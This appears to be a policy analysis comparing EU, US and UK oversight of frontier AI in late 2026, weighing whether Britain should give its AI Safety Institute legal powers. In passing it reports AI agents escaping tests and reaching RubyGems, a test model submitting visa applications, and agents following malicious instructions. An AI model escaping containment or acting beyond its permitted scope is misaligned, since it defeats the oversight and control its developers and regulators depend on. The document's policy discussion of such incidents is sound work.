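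Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, who says the Act is "product legislation", which makes it hard to interpret how it applies to unreleased models. The Commission responds that developers' duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

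The text offers some support to each side. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but legislators probably had planned trials in mind, not an agent that breaks out. The facts of each incident also matter. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI could hardly rely on an exemption for models not yet on the market.

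Soares writes that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. At the time, the AI Office could not yet fine anyone.

It does not appear to have fined a frontier developer since, or ordered one to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time, and the AI Office has said it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. But its restraint may also have a political cause. When the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". A fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would probably get the same reception.

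### American testers and presidential pressure

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Both companies signed voluntarily, as they did with AISI.

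In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the body CAISI, made it the industry's main point of contact in government, and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The officials who look for flaws in OpenAI's models are therefore also supposed to help defend the company against EU regulation, on a budget that is small for either job.

CAISI does not need permission to test models that anyone can download. It tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported in September 2025 that agents running on the most secure of them were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from their task.

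In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a 30-day window in which national security agencies could examine the models with the strongest cyber abilities. *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) stressed that participation was voluntary and that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

This leaves the US government with about as little formal power over developers as the UK government has. But a request from the White House can be enough to get them to agree, as the interruption of AISI's access showed. They have good reason to do so even when no AI law obliges them to, because the US government buys AI, controls exports and can do them many favours. This makes its influence strong, but it is also unpredictable, because developers have no published standard to meet and officials can use the same pressure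 for aims unrelated to safety.

### Can the White House Accord bind anyone?

On 29 September 2026 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Six companies signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord contains four commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but gives no dates.

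The deadlines came in December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

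On 6 December these were still promises. Some will be easy to keep. Anthropic, for example, engaged Accenture as an evaluator in September and might count that as hiring an auditor. The companies have set no date for finishing an audit and have not said in their published commitments who will read the results. Each also appears free to choose its own auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat were before the reform there.

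Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. It discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from that meeting, to work out how the government should handle AI. One of its leaders is to build a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents.

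After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but they did not cite a penalty.

A company that announced an audit and never commissioned one could still face legal consequences, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. But a company that hires a lenient auditor, and truthfully says it has hired an auditor, has deceived nobody. The accord is therefore most likely to bind companies only to visible steps such as hiring an auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, which would change this assessment if the resulting rules said what an audit must cover.

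### State laws and the bills in Congress

The firmest American rules come from two states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which rules about release would not cover. The law protects employees who report dangers and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

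New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Legislators first passed a tougher version that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on condition that they amend it, and the amendments removed the ban.

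Both laws make a developer answerable for breaking its own rules, and nobody in Britain has the power to do that. But neither law lets an official reject a framework for being too weak, so a developer that writes a vague framework risks less than one that makes precise promises. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Even if one such fine were certain, it would not deter a company that could save £40 million by breaking its framework. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. British officials benefit from California's law because they can read whatever it makes developers publish.

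Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Mills reports that the bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasts a year.

Anthropic had been circulating its own confidential bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic called that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

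There is a decent case for involving a court. The bill would give the federal government an explicit power to block a model on safety grounds, which it currently lacks, and a judge could stop a president from using that power against a company he disliked. The requirement that harm be imminent is harder to defend. Before release, officials may have good evidence that a model could help someone cause a catastrophe without being able to show that anyone is about to. The developer would also hold much of that evidence. Without licences, the government would have no simple way to remove a careless evaluator from the market.

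### Has legal power cost the EU access?

Narayan claimed that, as far as he knew, no statute outside the United States had secured early access to models, and the EU is not a counterexample. Its AI Office has no publicly known pre-release testing programme on the scale of AISI's. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that in September the Commission would not even comment on which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

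However, that is poor evidence that the law drove developers away. The EU had no comparable access to lose, and its power to demand access is only four months old. AISI had a head start of almost three years, and even its access broke down in September, though Britain had no law that could have caused this. The leading developers also signed the EU's Code and stayed in its market.

Some products have come late to Europe or not at all. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its complaint was mainly about data protection, and the decision affected customers' access to the models more than officials' ability to examine them. Still, a company willing to give up European customers over data protection rules might do the same over other rules.

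Neither the EU nor Britain has yet shown that it can get officials both answers to their questions and access to models before release. The EU has obtained answers through law, while Britain has obtained early access through developers' goodwill. A better test of the EU's law will come when the AI Office demands access to a new model that its developer would rather not share.

The table compares the three systems on 6 December 2026. "Promised" marks commitments that had yet to take effect.

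| Task | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | Developers set limits, within duties fixed by law | Developers set limits. Promised: minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027 | Developers set limits |
| Access | The AI Office can demand it | Developers grant it to CAISI and security agencies by agreement | Developers grant it to AISI by agreement |
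| Testing | Developers must test; the Code expects outside evaluators too, with exceptions | CAISI tests some models | AISI tests leading models |
| Verifying claims | The AI Office can demand evidence and has started to | California prohibits misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Promised: external auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | AISI checks some safeguards; the law requires no independent check |
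| Deciding on release | Developers | Developers, sometimes under White House pressure | Developers |
| Enforcing | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and recall; no known use against a frontier developer | California can seek up to $1 million per violation; no federal law specific to frontier safety. Promised: New York's law from 1 January 2027 | Nobody for frontier safety as such |
| Responding to incidents | Developers must report serious incidents; OpenAI missed one in May | Developers must report critical incidents to California. Promised: a federal reporting system | No general duty to report; AISI investigates and advises. Promised: a government response team |

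## Should Britain give its AI overseer legal powers?

Hardly anyone in British politics objects to independent experts testing frontier models. The argument in autumn 2026 was about whether developers should be free to refuse the tests. Two parliamentary committees asked for new laws, and on 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty for developers to have models tested before release.

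### What the committees want

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, makes the fullest case for legal powers. Seven of the committee's 11 members are Labour MPs, so support for this case extends beyond the opposition. The committee says voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a developer disagree about safety. AISI had already lost access in September, for 17 days by one count.

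Some of the ten gaps listed in the report have little to do with access. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. People harmed by a model have poor means of redress, and employees who report dangers have too little protection. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed, such as open-weight models.

The committee does not expect a single Act to solve all these problems, and describes five approaches that may all be necessary: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Ministers should explain how old and new laws would work together.

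The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of these. Britain has something like it for workplaces, where employers have had to protect their staff "so far as is reasonably practicable" since 1974. A court can compare one factory's precautions with those of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If they all skipped the same precaution, skipping it could start to look like normal practice.

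It is difficult to legislate for evidence of safety before release. In their letter to Burnham of 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations". The Straits Times summarised their warning as meaning that no reliable proof exists that these methods will work on more powerful systems. A law that demanded proof would therefore either stop every more powerful model or lead officials to accept weak evidence as proof. It would be more workable to require developers to hand over whatever evidence they have and let an overseer judge whether it is good enough for the risk.

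The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. It covers much more than frontier models. The committee heard about AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about systems that scan faces in public without consent. Many regulators deal with some of these harms, but no single body coordinates their work. Rijo (2026) counted 20 recommendations, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions, in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*.

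Its best argument is about liability. The committee found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The government has taken nearly the opposite position. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Baroness Chakrabarti quoted written evidence from Narayan's then department that organisations deploying AI "remain accountable for discriminatory outputs". But a hospital that buys a chatbot cannot retrain the underlying model, so if the fault lies in the model, the law has given the hospital a duty it cannot carry out.

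One regulator could struggle to do what both committees want. A body that dealt with every recruitment tool and face scanner in the country would receive a steady stream of complaints involving identifiable victims. Work on a catastrophe that has not happened would easily lose priority.

Blaise Metreweli, the chief of MI6, also called in early December for testing before release to become the norm (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Her speech makes it harder to treat compulsory testing as an idea that only campaigners take seriously, though it does not endorse the committees, because developers could make testing the norm without any law.

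### What ministers have offered

Over the autumn, ministers neither committed to a law nor ruled one out. In September a government spokesperson said nobody should assume that the existing framework would "always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A week later, in a letter to Liam Byrne, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He also denied sending Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the week before. In an October speech at Imperial College, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

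At Labour's party conference, Narayan had been more sceptical, saying he did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model here. Breese (2026) put this to lawyers for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, and John Buyers of the law firm CMS thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses anything else, the owners can sue, but that is usually a civil matter, not a crime.

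Even if Narayan were right about copyright, the argument would not help much, because a rule about training in Britain would not cover models that companies train abroad and sell here. The models that worry AISI are mostly trained abroad. Breese also describes Getty Images' case against Stability AI, in which Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

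Ministers do intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it will toughen the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and managed IT providers. Organisations will have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that cut corners will face bigger fines. The need is obvious. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though some of the increase may come from people getting better at spotting such attacks.

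These duties fall mainly on the organisations that AI might be used against. If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test in California and broke into a British hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack within a day. The developer might have noticed first and would know most about how to stop the agent, but it would have no general duty under British law to tell anyone.

Ministers have noticed the problem, and on 12 October the Cabinet Office promised to explore changes to the Bill and the wider regime, covering loss of control (AI systems that evade human oversight) and the reporting of near misses. It also passed on Narayan's request to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." By 30 November Burnham's office had announced only one amendment, a few days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. This narrower change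 would commit the government to reviewing whether the new rules should cover its own services. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee plans to test the Bill against the evidence it hears on how developers handle safety and incidents.

Burnham's four principles, also from 30 November, are much closer to the committee's list. In the transcript that Byrne published, they are control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". Under these principles, people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about what they know and report incidents rapidly. Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage the risks. Powerful models should be available to good actors but not to bad ones. Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in his own committee's report.

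The disagreement is over how to make developers comply. Burnham wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. That makes sense for a risk that crosses borders, but in Britain a treaty does not by itself change the law companies must obey. If the compact contained binding duties, Parliament would still have to pass an Act. Until Parliament legislates, the principles depend on developers' consent, including the one about experts inside laboratories. If a developer can end such a placement whenever it likes, the expert's access is no more secure than AISI's.

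### Would a law cost Britain access?

Reynolds gave ministers' clearest reason for holding back when he told the BBC that the challenge would be if Britain took a legal step and "as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". According to Constantin, he also said that no single country could pass such a law. The EU and California have both passed laws on frontier models, so he presumably meant that one country cannot control the risk alone. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported a similar remark, that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. The committee would agree, since it wrote that no single approach is sufficient.

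"Lost access" could mean that AISI loses its early look at new models. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could have this effect. It could also mean that British hospitals, banks and businesses lose the products themselves, which Reynolds seems to have had in mind, at least in part. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports his view that Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid making them harder to get. Losing them would be serious, as the committee's own report, using OECD estimates, puts the possible gain from AI at up to £38 billion of extra output a year.

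Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally he is right, just as Britain could keep the 737 MAX out of its airspace. But those terms would cover only models on sale. They would not stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model, and they would reach a developer's unreleased models only if Parliament made information about them a condition of selling the others. A developer that disliked the terms could also stop selling in Britain, which is what Reynolds worries about.

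So a lot depends on how likely developers are to leave. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much risk of that Britain could tolerate. Suppose voluntary access is worth *V* to the public and holds with probability *r*. Access required by law is worth *M*, but there is a probability *q* that developers leave, in which case Britain gets nothing. The law is better if:

(1 − *q*)*M* > *rV*

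If voluntary access holds nine times in ten (*r* = 0.9) and required access is worth 20% more (*M* = 1.2*V*), the law is better when *q*, the chance of developers leaving, is below 0.25. The table gives the break-even chance for some other values.

| Chance that voluntary access holds (*r*) | *M* = *V* | *M* = 1.2*V* | *M* = 1.5*V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 21% | 37% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 25% | 40% |
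| 0.7 | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% | 67% |

AISI has been testing models for about three years and the interruption lasted only weeks, so *r* is well above 0.9 if it is measured as the share of days on which access held. That measure overstates the reliability of the voluntary system, because early access matters most just before a launch, and it failed around the launch of a powerful model. One interruption is also little evidence of how often Washington or a developer will cause another.

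*M* could also be smaller than *V* if legal demands made developers' researchers more guarded with AISI. With *r* at 0.9 and *M* at 0.9*V*, Britain would gain nothing from the law even if every developer stayed.

The formula leaves out the value of the products, and Reynolds's case is strongest here. Suppose that when developers leave, Britain also loses 2*V* because nobody here can use their models. The condition becomes (1 − *q*)*M* − 2*qV* > *rV*, and with the original numbers *q* has to be below about 9%. Reynolds's argument can therefore hold even if developers would probably stay, as long as Britain would lose a great deal if they left.

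However, the calculation so far assumes that the overseer would use compulsion from the start. Parliament could instead create a reserve power, which the overseer would use only when a developer refused. If its mere existence drove nobody away, a reserve power would be worth:

*rV* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)*M*

With *r* at 0.9, *M* at 1.2*V* and *q* at 0.25, this comes to 0.99*V*, compared with 0.9*V* for either purely voluntary access or full compulsion. The improvement is modest because the overseer would need the power only one time in ten. It would disappear if passing the law had more than about a 9% chance of driving developers out before anyone used the power. But a power like this would barely affect a cooperative developer, so it gives developers less reason to leave than any other version.

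### How likely are developers to leave?

Developers already do most of what a modest law would require, including letting AISI test many of their models before release. A company that left the British market over such a law would be giving up customers to avoid a duty to accept a confidential test it already accepts voluntarily. The most likely reason to leave would be fear of the precedent. If Britain could demand early access, so could dozens of other governments, and a developer might withdraw from Britain to discourage them.

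The leading developers have stayed in the EU despite its AI Act, which gives officials wider powers than a right to test. That is encouraging, but the EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a developer would lose far less by leaving Britain. *Q* will also differ between companies. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so its threat to leave would be less believable than one from a company that only sells here.

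Narayan's October speech offers some evidence against his colleague's fears. He was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world", presumably Elon Musk, and to have seen the British position "upheld in practice". He said this just after mentioning the ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without consent. If a company linked to Musk gave way over content, it may also give way over testing. The comparison is limited, because access to an unreleased model could expose much more valuable secrets.

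Developers' own views also support government action, though a similar caution applies. Burnham told MPs that some people in the laboratories had said intervention was needed, and that "even they are becoming worried" about how fast things were moving. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, went further on the programme that interviewed Reynolds and said AI training should pause. But people who want governments to act may not want the British Parliament to act on its own. Companies may well prefer a single set of global rules to a British law, even if the global rules are never agreed.

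The American government's reaction is the hardest to predict. Reynolds told the BBC that much of the AI race is about competition between the United States and China, and a White House that sees AI this way may not like foreign officials demanding access to American models. If it told developers to refuse, they might all do so, even those that didn't mind the British law. But the interruption in September showed that holding back legislation doesn't guarantee access either. Britain could lower the risk of a refusal by accepting joint tests with CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, and by agreeing on how to protect the results.

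This suggests that *q* is low for a right to examine a model in confidence for a few weeks, probably below the 25% in the example. It is likely to be higher for a power to delay or block a sale, which could cost a developer far more. Ministers have treated the two powers as though they carried the same risk. Parliament could pass the right of access first and see how developers and Washington responded before deciding on the power to delay or block sales.

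### Who should hold the powers?

There are three main candidates, and AISI would do much of the testing under each.

| Design | Who could compel a developer | Who supports something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Powers for AISI | AISI | ControlAI, a campaign group |
| A separate regulator, advised by AISI | The new regulator | The Joint Committee on Human Rights, though for AI in general |
| New duties enforced by existing regulators | Ofcom, the Information Commissioner, the Financial Conduct Authority and others | Jonathan Reynolds and Lord Harper favour relying on existing regulators, though Reynolds opposes compulsory testing |

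ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards for frontier models. This is the quickest way to combine expertise with legal power, because AISI already has the expertise. It is also the design most likely to make developers guarded, because what their researchers tell AISI could lead to a fine.

Britain separates investigation from regulation in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch looks for the causes of accidents but does not assign blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the industry. AISI could keep a similar investigative role and leave penalties to another body.

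Separating AISI from the regulator would need careful rules about what AISI passes on. Developers would treat the two as one organisation if AISI had to share everything, but the regulator would have to make decisions without AISI's findings if it could share nothing. Parliament could list the few things AISI must report, such as evidence that a model poses a severe danger or that a developer has lied about a safeguard, and require it to keep the rest confidential. This might not reassure developers at first, which is presumably why officials worry about a new regulator.

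Using existing regulators would disturb AISI's relationships with developers least, though AISI is already less separate from regulators than it looks. According to Narayan, AISI's talks with Ofcom are partly meant to help Ofcom use its functions "upstream", before harm reaches the public. Developers must already assume that some of what AISI learns will influence a regulator, yet they have kept cooperating.

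#### Recruitment

Legal powers could help AISI to hire people who want their findings to have consequences. They could also put off researchers who came to do science and would have to prepare evidence for court. Longer waiting periods before staff can join a developer would deter others.

A separate regulator would compete with AISI for some of the same specialists. It would not need many, but they would have to be good enough to challenge AISI's advice. Employing twenty at AISI's top rate of £145,000 would cost £2.9 million a year before pensions and other costs. If Parliament let the regulator charge developers fees and set its own pay, as the Financial Conduct Authority does, it could offer higher salaries than AISI can.

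Spreading the work across existing regulators would cost more than it appears to. If ten regulators each needed five specialists in frontier AI, they would have to find 50 people, half the number of technical staff at AISI. Each team would also work alone in an organisation whose main work is something else.

#### Independence

AISI sits in the Cabinet Office, close to a Prime Minister who also wants AI companies to invest in Britain. If AISI could stop a release, developers and an American president would complain directly to Downing Street. ControlAI's proposal illustrates the problem, because it would make AISI independent "under" DSIT, which no longer exists. An Act could make AISI a separate legal body with a protected budget and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss. But AISI would then lose some of the closeness to the centre of government that helps it get warnings heard.

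Parliament could build the same protections into a new regulator from the start. The main danger would be capture, because the regulator would spend all its time with the same few companies. Publishing its decisions and reporting to a parliamentary committee would help, though not as much as having other industries to regulate.

Existing regulators are already legally independent of ministers, but they also have other goals. In a Lords debate on 4 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. That approach is reasonable for a tool that sorts insurance claims but a poor fit for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a regulator with a growth duty would be under pressure to weigh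 a small chance of mass death against short-term gains for the technology sector.

The separate regulator is the best option for trust and independence, provided that Parliament gets the rules on sharing information right. Its weakness is the time it would take to set up. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its first main duties took effect in March 2025, even though Ofcom already existed and had been preparing for years. A new body would probably take longer. In the meantime, Parliament could give the right of access to an existing regulator, with AISI's staff doing the examination.

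#### Deadlines and definitions

Small details in the law could decide whether legal powers work, whoever holds them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found such details in an American proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

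Parliament would face the same choice in writing a British law. If a model could go on sale once the deadline passed, even with testing unfinished, its developer would have little reason to help AISI finish on time. If it could not go on sale until AISI had finished, a staff shortage at AISI would hold up every developer, including the careful ones. It would be fairer to both AISI and developers to set a fixed deadline but pause it while a developer withholds something AISI has asked for.

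Incident reporting depends just as much on wording. The institute points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had not settled which incidents companies must report. Near misses involving AI will be harder to define. If an agent tries to access a restricted system during a test, fails and gives up, that may be a near miss or a successful test. Without a legal definition, each developer will decide for itself.
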